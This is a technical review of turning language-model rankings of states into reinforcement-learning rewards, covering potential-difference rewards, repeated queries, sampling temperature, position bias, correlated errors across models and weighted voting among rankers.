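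Vote shares also affect the size of the reward. When the ranker's votes on a pair split evenly, the two scores approach each other, so the potential-difference reward approaches zero. Lin and colleagues designed their method this way because they reasoned that giving no reward is better than giving a misleading one. However, if the ranker is always wrong about a pair, the reward is large and in the wrong direction.

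A single query can sometimes give the vote share. If the model answers immediately, the token probabilities that Lee and colleagues use as labels are the shares that unlimited repetitions would produce. Ten sampled answers give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 15 percentage points when the true share is 60%.

When Lee and colleagues ask for reasoning, the model writes an explanation and then assigns probabilities to the two answers. The probabilities depend on that one explanation, and another might have led to a different preference. A method called self-consistency samples several explanations and takes the majority of their final answers, so it can also average over this variation.

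### The effect of sampling temperature

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. For a model that answers immediately with one of two tokens, suppose the right answer has probability p at temperature 1. At temperature T, its probability becomes

p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)].

Temperature changes how often the more likely answer appears, but not which answer is more likely, so it doesn't change the highest accuracy that voting can reach. An answer with a 60% probability at temperature 1 has a 55% probability at temperature 2 and 69% at temperature 0.5, and its probability approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0. An answer that starts at 30% falls to 16% at temperature 0.5 and approaches 0% as the temperature approaches 0.

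For such a model, one query at temperature 0 gives the same answer as unlimited votes at temperature 1, and it takes far less compute. That one query would raise the uniform ranker's accuracy from 60% to 100% and lower the split ranker's to 50%.

This shortcut can fail when the model reasons first. Suppose the most likely line of reasoning has a 40% probability and leads to the wrong answer, while two others have a 30% probability each and lead to the right one. At temperature 0, the model will tend to follow the most likely line and be wrong every time. At temperature 1, it will be right 60% of the time, and voting can improve on that. This may be why turning off sampling lowered accuracy in *Rating Roulette*, while taking the majority of several sampled runs raised it.

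Lowering the temperature makes answers more consistent without necessarily making them more accurate. In Yagubyan's experiment, lowering it from 1 to 0 reduced the share of answers that differed from the majority answer from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini's answers to one question still split evenly at temperature 0. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to small numerical differences in how the provider runs the model. Position bias is another possible explanation. The main experiment randomised the order of the responses, and if the temperature test did too, the answers of a model that always picked the first response would also split about evenly.

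Yagubyan recommends at least ten repetitions at temperature 0, citing the finding that eleven answers give the same verdict as 50 answers 95% of the time. But those answers were sampled at temperature 1. At temperature 0, most repetitions return the same answer, so an experimenter who plans to combine answers by voting should sample at the temperature where the test pairs showed a benefit.

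## Reinforcement learning with repeated rankings

Lin and colleagues compare the two ways of turning scores into a reward. If s(t) is the score of the state at step t, the direct reward is r(t) = s(t) and the potential-difference reward is r(t) = s(t) − s(t − 1).

The choice of reward affects how much repeated queries can help. Split votes shrink the difference reward, but the direct reward can stay large because both scores may be high.

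### Waiting, circling and wandering

Suppose the score model gives 0 to the starting state of the key-and-door grid, 1 to holding the key, 2 to standing in the open doorway and 3 to reaching the goal. An agent that waits in the doorway for 50 steps collects 100 points of direct reward, far more than it would get by walking on to the goal and ending the episode. With the difference reward, it earns nothing for those 50 steps because the score doesn't change. Walking in circles also earns nothing overall, because the agent loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out.

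The same cancellation limits the damage from a wrong score. If the score of a useless corner is 2 points too high, an agent with the difference reward gains 2 extra points when it enters the corner and loses them when it leaves. With the direct reward, it gains 2 extra points on every step it spends there. Even with the difference reward, an agent that has not yet found the goal may stay in the corner to avoid losing the 2 points.

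However, the difference reward gives the agent no reason to hurry. Over an episode of T steps, all the intermediate scores cancel, and the total is

s(T) − s(0).

An agent that reaches the goal in 10 steps earns the same total as one that takes 50, so Lin and colleagues consider a step penalty, a fixed amount subtracted at every step, essential for both rewards. If the goal's score is 5 points above the start's and the penalty is 0.1, the faster agent earns 4 points and the slower one earns nothing. The experimenter can instead multiply the reward at step t by 0.99ᵗ. An agent that gains half a point on each of its first 10 steps then earns 4.7 points, but only 3.2 if it stands still for 40 steps first.

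With the difference reward, waiting gives the agent a negative reward under any positive penalty, but with the direct reward, the penalty must exceed the score of the best state in which the agent could wait. For example, if the square beside the goal scores 1.5 and the penalty is 1, the agent still gains half a point for every step it waits there.

In the workshop paper, Lin and colleagues tested penalties from 1 to 1.8 in Lock. They trained three agents for each setting, using a score model built from ground-truth rankings. Agents with the difference reward learned at similar speeds whatever the penalty. With the direct reward, many penalties prevented the agent from learning the task, even though the rankings behind the scores were correct. In the full paper, a common discount factor such as 0.99 worked well with the difference reward, while the direct reward needed further tuning.

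### Adding the difference to a task reward

*MARS-RA* also uses score differences, but it adds them to a reward for the task itself. The robots earn +1 for completing the task and −1 for a collision or for running out of time. The shaping reward is

F = γψ(s′) − ψ(s),

where s and s′ are the states before and after the step, ψ is a robot's potential, and γ is the discount factor, 0.99. The method sets the potential to zero when the episode ends. If we discount each F by γ and add them up over an episode, every term cancels except −ψ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state.

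This total is the same however the robot behaves, so the shaping can't change which policy is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999, and later work extended it to potentials that change during training. Even a ranker that is always wrong leaves the best policy unchanged, though it may make that policy much harder to find.

Used alone, this kind of shaping would make every policy equally good, so the robots' only incentive to finish the task is the separate +1. Lin and colleagues have no task reward, so their score differences must guide the agent to the goal and, with the help of a penalty or discount, give it an incentive to get there soon. If the ranker mistakenly scores a useless state above the goal, the best policy under their reward may be to go to that state instead.

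### How a split vote becomes a zero reward

Lin and colleagues base their case for repeated queries on two short proofs. Lemma 1 is the equivalence between training on every answer and training on vote shares. If q is the share of answers that put state b above state a, and d is the score difference s(b) − s(a), the loss on the pair is

L(d) = −q log sigmoid(d) − (1 − q) log sigmoid(−d).

For example, if four of five answers favour b, the first logarithm appears four times and the second once, so dividing by five gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

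Theorem 1 describes what happens as the vote approaches an even split. With q = ½ and p = sigmoid(d), the loss becomes

L = −½ log[p(1 − p)].

The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is ½, so the loss is smallest there, at log 2. When p is ½, d is zero, so the two states have equal scores and the difference reward for moving between them is zero.

The proof treats the rest of the loss as independent of these two scores. In practice, the same states also appear in other pairs, which can make the two scores differ again. Suppose four squares form a block. From A, the agent can step to B or C, and from either of those to D, which is nearest the goal. The ranker splits evenly between A and B, but 90% of its answers favour C over A, D over C and D over B. If each score can take any value, the best fit puts B 0.23 above A. The step from A to B therefore earns a small reward in the right direction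 instead of none, compared with 1.68 for the step from A to C. This is useful if the ranker's preferences in the other three pairs are right, but wrong answers about neighbouring pairs could also give the step from A to B a reward in the wrong direction.

Lin and colleagues illustrate the theorem with heat maps of MultiLock. Each map shows the score that the model gives to an agent standing on each square. They trained three score models on rankings whose vote shares they had set themselves:

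- When every ranking was correct and unanimous, scores rose smoothly along the route from the first room to the last.
- When the votes were split evenly everywhere, all squares had the same score.
- When the votes were split evenly only inside one block, the scores outside it still rose in the right order.

The third map is the most useful in practice, because it suggests that a ranker can be confused about one block of states without spoiling the reward elsewhere. An agent gets little guidance while crossing that block. But the maps start from votes that are already split, so they don't show whether a real ranker's votes split on the pairs it tends to get wrong.

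### When the votes don't split

The theorem applies only when a ranker gives different answers to the same query. Lin and colleagues describe inconsistent rankings as an approximation of ranking errors, but systematic errors recur across repeated queries. A ranker that fails to account for the locked door may rank a step towards the key as worse in all five answers, and training then pushes the scores apart in the wrong order.

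This error makes the agent lose points on the way to the key. If the key is four steps from the start and the agent loses 1 point per step, it has lost 4 points by the time it reaches the key. It regains them on the way to the door and the goal, so finishing the task may still earn the highest total. But an agent that begins by moving at random gets only the losses at first, and more queries will not remove them.

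Random errors can also agree by chance. Five coin flips all come up the same 2 × (½)⁵ = 1/16 of the time, or about 6%. The table shows how often the votes of a ranker that guesses would be evenly split or unanimous.

| Answers per pair | Even split | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | never | 6% |
| 10 | 25% | 0.2% |

With 2,200 pairs, guessing five times per pair would produce about 140 unanimous verdicts, and half of them would be wrong. Five votes also can't split evenly, so a pair's own votes never give it a reward of exactly zero. The closest split is 3–2, which guessing produces on 62.5% of pairs. Opposite errors on similar pairs may still cancel in the score model.

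One experiment in the workshop paper tests whether the size of the reward matters or only its sign. Lin and colleagues trained a score model on Llama-3 70B's rankings in Lock and MultiLock. They then replaced each resulting difference reward with a fixed positive or negative amount, compressed large rewards with a smooth curve, or rescaled rewards at random. They tried five ranges for each method, from ±1 to ±50. None of the methods tended to beat the original rewards. Random rescaling led to significantly worse returns in 6 of the 10 combinations of grid and range, while the other two methods did less harm.

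The original reward sizes therefore seem worth keeping, though not necessarily because they measure the ranker's confidence. Keeping only the sign also stops gains and losses around a loop from canceling, so the agent can earn reward by going in circles. Suppose three steps around a loop earn 1 point each and the fourth loses 3. The total is zero, but if every gain becomes +1 and every loss −1, the agent earns 2 points per lap and can keep circling forever.

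### Results with one answer per pair

In their main comparison, Lin and colleagues found that when the rankings came from GPT-4, Llama-3 70B or the ground truth, agents in the grids learned fastest and reached the highest final returns with the difference reward. With rankings from Mixtral or Llama-3 8B, no method converged in Lock or MultiLock.

A single answer always gives a vote share of 0 or 1, so the score model can detect uncertainty only when the ranker gives conflicting answers about similar pairs. This was evidently not enough for the two weaker rankers in the harder grids, where their score models ordered 55% to 74% of pairs correctly.

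The results on the simulated robots were closer. The three tasks are Inverted Pendulum, in which a cart balances a pole; Reacher, in which an arm moves its tip to a target; and Hopper, the one-legged robot. The difference reward mostly matched the direct reward or did slightly better. In Reacher, it beat the direct reward and performed about as well as the hand-written reward.

The exception was Hopper with Mixtral or Llama-3 8B as the ranker, where the direct reward did better. A prompt about speed could have this effect because the two rewards add up differently. If a state's score is the robot's speed, the direct rewards add up to roughly the distance travelled, which is what Hopper should maximise. The difference rewards add up to the final speed minus the initial speed, so a robot that hops at a steady speed earns nothing after its first few steps.

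With GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B, the same prompt led to difference rewards that worked slightly better than the direct ones, perhaps because these models also took the robot's balance into account. In principle, the difference reward suits tasks that end at a goal better than tasks that require the agent to keep doing something.

The step penalty causes a related problem in Inverted Pendulum. The episode ends when the pole falls, so a penalty on every step makes falling early more attractive. To prevent this, the drop in score when the pole falls must outweigh all the penalties the agent would avoid by falling. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, those penalties could total up to 100 times the penalty for one step.

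### Simulated rankers with random errors

Lin and colleagues ran their simulation with random errors in MultiLock, at accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. They trained score models on one, two, three, four, five or ten simulated answers per pair, and trained three agents for each combination of accuracy and number of answers.

The agents' returns rose gradually with the number of queries. At 60% accuracy, agents trained on one answer per pair had zero return, while those trained on ten came close to the best possible return. At the higher accuracies, two or more answers per pair could be enough for agents to learn quickly.

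A second answer reduces the number of confident mistakes, although it doesn't make a majority vote more accurate if a coin toss settles ties. When each answer is right 90% of the time, two independent answers are both right on 81% of pairs of states, both wrong on 1% and split on 18%. The share of pairs with a full-strength wrong label therefore falls from 10% to 1%, while most of the correct labels keep their full strength. At 60% accuracy, both answers are right on 36% of pairs and both wrong on 16%, so the signal is still weak.

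The near-optimal result at 60% also depends on the score model. Ten independent votes would raise the accuracy of the labels only to about 73%. If the score model also combined evidence from three similar pairs, as in the earlier toy example, it would have 30 votes and be about 86% accurate. In the single-query experiments in MultiLock, agents failed with score models that were 66% accurate and succeeded with one that was 96% accurate. 86% is between these, so the good returns are plausible.

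These favourable results depend on errors that were independent across simulated answers. If Lin and colleagues had repeated the same errors in all ten answers, the extra queries would not have changed the vote shares.

A more realistic simulation would keep some errors fixed across repeats and vary the rest. It could also concentrate the fixed errors on steps towards the key, where a ranker that ignores the lock would make them. An experimenter could then increase the share of fixed errors from zero to find the point at which ten queries no longer help.

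### Mixtral with five answers per pair

Lin and colleagues also tested repeated queries on a real model. They asked Mixtral five times about each pair in four environments: 1,800 pairs in NoLock, 2,200 in Lock, and 1,000 each in Inverted Pendulum and Reacher. They then trained five agents for each reward.

In all four environments, the difference reward based on five answers produced the fastest learning and the highest returns. It helped most in Lock, where agents had failed to learn from Mixtral's single answers. This is the best evidence in the two papers that repeated queries can help a real ranker of moderate accuracy. It also implies that some of Mixtral's errors in Lock were random, since repeating the same errors would not have improved the reward.

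The form of the reward also mattered. According to Lin and colleagues' workshop version, the difference reward based on one answer matched or beat the direct reward based on five answers in most of the environments. An experimenter using the direct reward could therefore gain at least as much from switching to the difference reward, which requires no extra queries, as from asking Mixtral four more times.

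Split votes may explain why the two changes work well together. Suppose Mixtral is right 65% of the time on every pair in Lock, with independent errors. After five answers, the majority would be wrong on 24% of pairs, but about three quarters of those votes would be 3–2, so most of the wrong rewards would be small. With a single answer, 35% of the labels would be wrong, and every wrong reward would be at full strength. These figures are illustrative, because Lin and colleagues did not publish Mixtral's vote shares.

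They measured the agents' returns but not the accuracy of the combined answers, so we can't tell whether the gain came from correcting wrong rankings or from reducing the reward on uncertain pairs. We could separate these effects by measuring how often the five-vote majority was correct and the returns of agents trained on majority labels instead of vote shares. If agents learned equally well from majority labels, the gain would come from correcting wrong rankings.

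The choice of model also limits what we can conclude. Mixtral was the least consistent of the four rankers, so it was the most likely to benefit from voting. Lin and colleagues never repeated queries to Llama-3 8B and did not try five answers in MultiLock or Hopper. Voting's success with Mixtral, at 65% accuracy in Lock, does not show that it could make up for Llama-3 8B's 54% accuracy.

Finally, asking for five answers per pair takes five times as many queries as asking for one. The test in Lock used 11,000 answers from Mixtral, five for each of 2,200 pairs, compared with 3,500 in the main single-query experiments. It is not clear whether the single-answer agents in this comparison learned from the same 2,200 pairs or from the larger set, but either way they had far fewer answers to learn from. Lin and colleagues did not test single answers on 11,000 different pairs, which would also have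 given the score model more evidence, including evidence about states that the 2,200 pairs missed. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of repetition from the benefit of more data.

### Repeated rankings for teams of agents

In their later work on teams, Lin and colleagues combined fewer answers, with four queries per pair. They used synthetic rankings that were 70% and 80% accurate and trained three agents for each method. If the errors in the four answers were independent, a majority vote with random tie-breaking would be right on 78% and 90% of pairs, respectively. Both accuracies are well above the 60% used in the hardest single-agent simulation.

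As a real ranker, they used the compressed Llama-3.1 70B and asked it about each pair twice, so that contradictory answers could reduce the reward for that pair. They asked Llama-3.1 8B, the weakest ranker, about each pair only once. The team trained on its rankings failed in Two-Switch, but it is unknown whether repeated queries would have prevented this.

### How *MARS-RA* uses repeated comparisons

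*MARS-RA* goes further by varying the number of queries for all five of its rankers, three of which are small. However, the rankers compare robots rather than states. The robots learn with MAPPO, a standard algorithm for training teams of agents.

The method fits Bradley–Terry scores to the comparisons and converts them into potentials, one for each robot, that are positive and add up to 1. With two robots, each robot's potential is the share of comparisons it wins, counting a tie as half a win. Suppose the ranker compares the two images once in each order. If it picks the same robot both times, that robot's potential is 1 and the other's is 0. If it always picks the first image, each robot wins once and both potentials are 0.5, so the reward favours neither robot.

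With so few answers, the potentials can jump sharply between decisions. A robot that wins both comparisons at one moment and loses both at the next gets a shaping reward of −1, as large as the penalty for a collision. If a robot has a steady 60% chance of winning each comparison and the answers are independent, the standard deviation of its potential is

√(0.6 × 0.4/K),

where K is the number of comparisons. This is 0.35 for two comparisons and 0.12 for sixteen. More queries therefore make the reward steadier even if the ranker's usual preference is wrong.

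A weight, ρ, controls how much the shaping counts relative to the task reward. The table gives final success rates in percent, with standard errors, for different values of ρ. By default, the ranker is Gemini-2.5-Pro, queried once for each ordered pair of robots.

| Weight ρ | Pass Gate | Herd Sheep | Collect Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (task reward only) | 2 ± 0 | 6 ± 2 | 3 ± 1 |
| 0.03 | 35 ± 3 | 52 ± 4 | 33 ± 6 |
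| 0.1 | 50 ± 3 | 66 ± 2 | 44 ± 3 |
| 0.5 | 53 ± 2 | 66 ± 1 | 47 ± 4 |
| 1 | 52 ± 1 | 68 ± 3 | 46 ± 2 |
| 5 | 40 ± 7 | 51 ± 5 | 39 ± 4 |

The robots almost never succeed without the comparisons. With a weight between 0.1 and 1, they succeed about half the time or more in most cases, even though Gemini orders only 63% to 77% of pairs correctly. *MARS-RA* tested other methods too, and none reached 50% on any of the three tasks. A weight of 5 lowers the success rate and makes it more variable. In theory, the weight does not change which policy is best, so the decline suggests that strong but unreliable shaping makes learning harder.

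Agents can probably tolerate such an inaccurate ranker partly because they still receive the task reward. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the score model is the agent's only source of information about the goal, so it is risky to apply an accuracy threshold from one method to the other. A model with 70% accuracy may be useful for shaping but inadequate as the only source of reward.

### More queries to small models

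*MARS-RA* trained teams with each ranker at different numbers of queries, with five training runs for each combination. Success rates rose with the ranker's accuracy and with the number of queries. Extra queries helped more when the ranker was a less accurate model.

*MARS-RA* partly fills the gap that Lin and colleagues left. It repeated queries to weak rankers, whose accuracy averaged 43% to 52%, and their teams improved. But it doesn't measure how accurate the combined comparisons were, so we still can't tell how many wrong rankings the extra answers corrected.

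The pattern is also the reverse of what simple voting would predict. If errors were independent and every pair equally hard, five votes would raise a ranker from 70% to 84%, but only from 52% to 54%. The stronger models should have gained more. There are several possible reasons why they didn't:

- More of their errors may be systematic, which would fit the earlier estimate that over half of Gemini's errors were consistent misjudgements.
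- Their teams may already be limited by something other than the ranker, such as how well the robots can learn to control the flock.
- The small models' accuracy may look too low because the paper counts their ties as errors, in which case voting would have more to work with.
- The small models' rewards may benefit more from becoming steadier, even where the order stays wrong.

Measuring the accuracy of the fitted scores at each number of queries would help distinguish these explanations. If accuracy rose along with the success rate, the extra answers would be correcting errors. If only the success rate rose, a steadier reward would be the more likely explanation.

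The trial in a scanned room is one example of a small model queried many times, with Qwen3-VL 8B making 16 comparisons per decision. After 70 million training steps in simulation, the team succeeded more than 67% of the time. The same policy then controlled two real robots and succeeded in 16 of 25 attempts (64%, with a 95% interval of about 45% to 80%).

That simulated result is better than the 52% Gemini's team achieved in the original Pass Gate with one query in each order. However, the small model's team trained for 20 million more steps and in a different room, where its ranker was far more accurate than before. No team trained in the scanned room with fewer comparisons, so the effect of the repeats is unknown.

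*MARS-RA* also does not test whether the extra queries would be better used on new comparisons. Its method ranks the robots throughout training, so the equivalent test would fix the total number of queries and compare many answers at a few decisions with a few answers at many decisions. In the published experiments, a team whose ranker answered more queries per comparison had more answers in total to learn from.

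## Combining answers from different models and prompts

A ranker that doesn't account for the locked door will get the same steps wrong however often the experimenter repeats the question. A second model, or the same model with a different prompt, may get those steps right, but combining the answers helps only if the two rankers make errors on different pairs.

Suppose three rankers each order 70% of pairs correctly and never change their answers, so repeating a query doesn't improve accuracy. If their errors are independent, at least two of them are wrong on 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6% of pairs, so a majority vote is right on the other 78.4%.

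Now suppose all three misjudge the same 24% of pairs, such as steps towards a key that lies away from the goal. Each also misjudges another 6%, scattered independently over the remaining pairs. A majority vote corrects most of the scattered errors but none of the shared ones, so its accuracy is about 75%. Adding more rankers with the same shared errors could not raise it above 76%, whereas adding rankers whose errors were all independent would bring it close to 100%.

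Other patterns of overlap are possible with the same three accuracies:

| Where the three rankers err | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| Never on the same pair | 100% |
| Independently | 78% |
| Mostly on the same pairs | 75% |
| Always on the same pairs | 70% |
| Always in twos, with the third ranker right | 55% |

A second ranker can also improve the reward without a majority vote. If the two rankers disagree and the score model learns from both answers, the pair counts as an even split, which pulls the potential-difference reward towards zero. Two of the independent rankers would both be right on 49% of pairs, both wrong on 9% and split on 42%, so the share of pairs with a full-strength wrong label would fall from 30% to 9%. If the rankers shared most of their errors, it would fall only to 24%.

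### Asking in both orders

The easiest way to vary the question is to reverse the order of the two states, which requires neither a second model nor a new prompt. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this changes a model's answer. Eight recent models compared versions of a chatbot's reply that differed only in where an advertisement appeared, and chose the first version, the second or a tie. When the two versions swapped places, the models contradicted their earlier verdicts in 31% of comparisons on average, and even the most stable model did so in 24%.

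Most of the models had a measurable lean. When asked which version was better overall, six favoured the second position and Llama 4 Maverick favoured the first. To measure this, Ai and colleagues add a position term, δ, to the Bradley–Terry model. Leaving out ties, the probability of choosing the candidate listed first becomes

P(first) = sigmoid(d + δ),

where d is the first candidate's score minus the second's.

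Suppose a ranker with no lean would prefer the better of two states 60% of the time, so d is 0.41 when the better state comes first. With a lean of δ = 1 toward the first-listed state, the ranker chooses the better state 80% of the time when it is listed first but only 36% of the time when it is listed second. If the experimenter always lists the better state second, more repetitions make the majority vote more likely to be wrong. If half the queries use each order, the better state wins 58% of the votes, so repeating the queries helps.

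This works for a lean of any size, because the better state's two probabilities, sigmoid(d + δ) and sigmoid(d − δ), add up to more than 1 whenever d is positive. A stronger lean brings the combined share closer to 50%, so the experimenter needs more votes to see the difference.

The experimenter has to add up the votes from both orders before taking a majority. In the example, taking a separate majority for each order would favour the better state in one order and the worse state in the other, so the result would be a tie no matter how many queries were made.

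When queried once in each order, the ranker in the example is right both times on about 29% of pairs, wrong both times on 13%, and gives contradictory answers on the rest. As with any second answer, taking the majority is no more accurate than a single query in a random order, but it reduces the share of full-strength wrong labels from 42% to 13%.

*MARS-RA* adds up the wins from both image orders before fitting its scores, so if a model always picks the first image, its votes cancel out. The paper does not compare using one order with using both, so it is unclear how much the second order contributes to its results.

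For Lin and colleagues' yes-or-no prompt, asking about the reverse move as well cancels a lean towards "Yes" in the same way.

Reversing the order does not correct other errors. For example, a ranker that ignores the lock prefers the wrong state in either order. In *LLMAdBench*, GPT-5.4 had no detectable lean on overall preference, but its verdicts still changed in 13% of comparisons when the advertisement had a "sponsored" label and 23% when it did not. Those changes look more like random error, which ordinary repetition can also reduce.

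### How often different models make the same mistake

Almost all the evidence about shared errors comes from text. Lin and colleagues tested four models on the same grids but did not publish how often the models misjudged the same pairs. In *MARS-RA*, each model judged images from its own team of robots, so the models' errors can't be compared case by case. The arithmetic of voting is the same for states as for text, but how often models make the same errors has to be measured for each task.

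Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, whose questions usually had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

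Models chose the same wrong option more often if they came from the same company or were more accurate. In the regression for Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies would choose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. If both were one standard deviation more accurate, the figure would be about 74%. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company added 7 points and a shared base architecture 8, while the same increase in both models' accuracy added 5.

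Models from different companies can still make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

These percentages do not transfer directly to state pairs. With only two possible answers, two rankers that are both wrong always agree, so the useful quantity is how often they are wrong on the same pair. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure called error consistency:

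k = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap).

The overlap is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. Two rankers with 70% accuracy and independent errors would overlap on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of questions. The rankers in the earlier example share most of their errors and overlap on 89%, so k is (0.89 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.74. k is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when they are identical.

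Goel and colleagues extended this measure to account for which wrong option a model chooses and how much probability it gives each option. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so difficulty did not explain most of the trend.

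Two strong rankers may therefore make fewer errors but have a larger share of them in common. Weak rankers probably share a smaller proportion of their errors, which helps when combining their answers, but they also make more errors.

### Nine judges, eight judges and three

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested panels of models. Nine models from seven families answered 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the more plausible of two explanations, which is closer to ranking two states. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people.

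| Dataset | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Prediction for independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | about 94% |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | about 92% |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | about 96% |

On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the formula for correlated votes given earlier, nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones, and five were equivalent to almost 2. On the task of choosing the better of two chatbot responses, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent ones.

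All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI questions. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such question. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time. A unanimous panel can be wrong, just as one model can give the same wrong answer many times.

Some of these questions are ambiguous, and the judges may share a reasonable reading that most people rejected. Kohli allowed for this by grouping questions according to how much the 100 people disagreed, but the grouping explained only 7% of the shortfall on MNLI with three groups and 14% with ten. Questions that people find easy can still be hard for every model.

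The comparison with the best judge also somewhat understates the panel's usefulness, because an experimenter without a ground truth does not know which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel did 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random would on average.

In *LLMAdBench*, a majority vote of the eight models matched the human answer in 47.87% of comparisons with labelled advertisements and 50.43% with unlabelled ones. The best single models scored 48.14% and 50.32%, so voting made almost no difference. With three possible answers, random guessing would average 33%.

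The models often disagreed, but disagreement alone does not make voting useful. Voting can reduce the models' individual errors, but it does not remove their shared preference for placing the advertisement at the end. With unlabelled advertisements, seven of the eight models liked that position best, while people preferred a place late in the reply but still inside it.

Ai and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on some of the human judgements and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy rose from 40.25% to 50.54% with labelled advertisements and from 36.52% to 55.76% with unlabelled ones. Both results were better than the eight-model vote's.

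Much of this advantage came from learning when people would call a tie. With unlabelled advertisements, the trained model recognised 53% of the human ties and GPT-5.4 recognised 3%. When people preferred the first version, GPT-5.4 agreed 55% of the time and the trained model 50%. When they preferred the second, GPT-5.4 agreed 65% of the time and the trained model 63%. The small model therefore learned something from human labels that was missing from the vote, but these results don't show that it was better at choosing between two unequal candidates.

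An earlier study, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), found more benefit from a panel. It compared a panel of three smaller models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, with GPT-4. The models judged whether answers to factual questions matched reference answers. The table gives agreement with people as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

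| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best of the three smaller models | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

Verga and colleagues' panel of judges beat GPT-4 on all three datasets and cost about one seventh as much to run. But its best member did nearly as well on two datasets and slightly better on the third, so most of the advantage over GPT-4 came from the choice of models and only a little from combining them. Combining the judges helped more when they ranked whole chatbots. The panel's scores had a correlation of 0.917 with a public leaderboard, compared with 0.883 for the best members and 0.817 for GPT-4.

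These results are compatible with Kohli's. Using a panel reduces the risk of relying on a poor judge, but a panel seldom does much better than the best judge available. This protection matters less for state ranking, where a few dozen labelled pairs may be enough to identify a clearly better model.

### Combining two models through training

One model can also learn from another's answers while keeping some of its own knowledge. Goel and colleagues tested this with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. Each pair had a supervisor with 1 to 3 billion parameters that had already been trained on the task, and a student with 7 to 9 billion that had not. Training on the supervisors' answers raised the students' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the supervisors' average of 79.2%.

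The gains were larger when the supervisor and student had made different mistakes at the start. The correlation between the two models' similarity and the student's improvement was −0.85, and still −0.35 after Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' difference in accuracy. Some of the improvement came from drawing out information already in the student, and some from information that only the supervisor had.

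The score models in Lin and colleagues' grids start from random weights, so they have no prior knowledge of keys and doors to correct the ranker with. A pretrained model might be able to correct the ranker if the two made different mistakes. No one has tested this on the grids.

### Giving better rankers more weight

A simple majority can be worse than its best member even when all the errors are independent. Take Llama-3 70B, Mixtral and Llama-3 8B, with their accuracies of 89%, 65% and 54% in Lock. If their errors were independent, the majority of the three would be right on

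0.89 × (1 − 0.35 × 0.46) + 0.11 × 0.65 × 0.54 ≈ 79%

of pairs, 10 points below Llama-3 70B alone. The two weaker models would outvote it when it was right more often than they would correct it.

When errors are independent and both answers are equally likely in advance, the best weight for a ranker with accuracy p is log(p/(1 − p)). This gives 2.09 for Llama-3 70B, 0.62 for Mixtral and 0.16 for Llama-3 8B. The two smaller weights add up to only 0.78, so the weighted vote always returns Llama-3 70B's answer. It would take four independent rankers as accurate as Mixtral, all in agreement, to outweigh it.

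The weights require an estimate of each ranker's accuracy. With 100 labelled pairs, a ranker measured at 65% accuracy has a 95% interval of about 56% to 74%, so its weight could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.1. That is precise enough to separate Mixtral from Llama-3 70B, but not to separate two similar rankers, which might as well have equal weights. The same pairs also show which errors the rankers share.

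Without labels, it is possible to estimate accuracy from agreement alone. Write m = 2 × accuracy − 1 for each ranker, so that m is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection, and write c = 2 × agreement − 1 for each pair of rankers. If the errors are independent, and equally likely whichever state is better, c for two rankers is the product of their m values. With three rankers A, B and C, this gives

m(A) = √[c(A,B) × c(A,C) / c(B,C)].

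Suppose A agrees with B on 66% of pairs and with C on 58%, while B and C agree on 54%. Then m(A) = √(0.32 × 0.16/0.08) = 0.8, so A's accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 70% for B and 60% for C. The estimate for A is sensitive to sampling error because B and C are weak. With 1,000 pairs, the true rate of agreement between B and C could be from 51% to 57%. A's estimated accuracy would be about 80% if the rate were 57%, but above 100%, which is impossible, if it were 51%.

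Shared errors cause a worse problem, which more data cannot fix. Suppose B and C both rank states by straight-line distance, give identical answers and are right on 60% of pairs, while A accounts for the lock and is right on 90%. If A's errors are independent of theirs, A agrees with each of them 58% of the time. The formula then estimates A's accuracy at 58% and that of B and C at 100%, so it gives nearly all the weight to the two rankers that ignore the lock.

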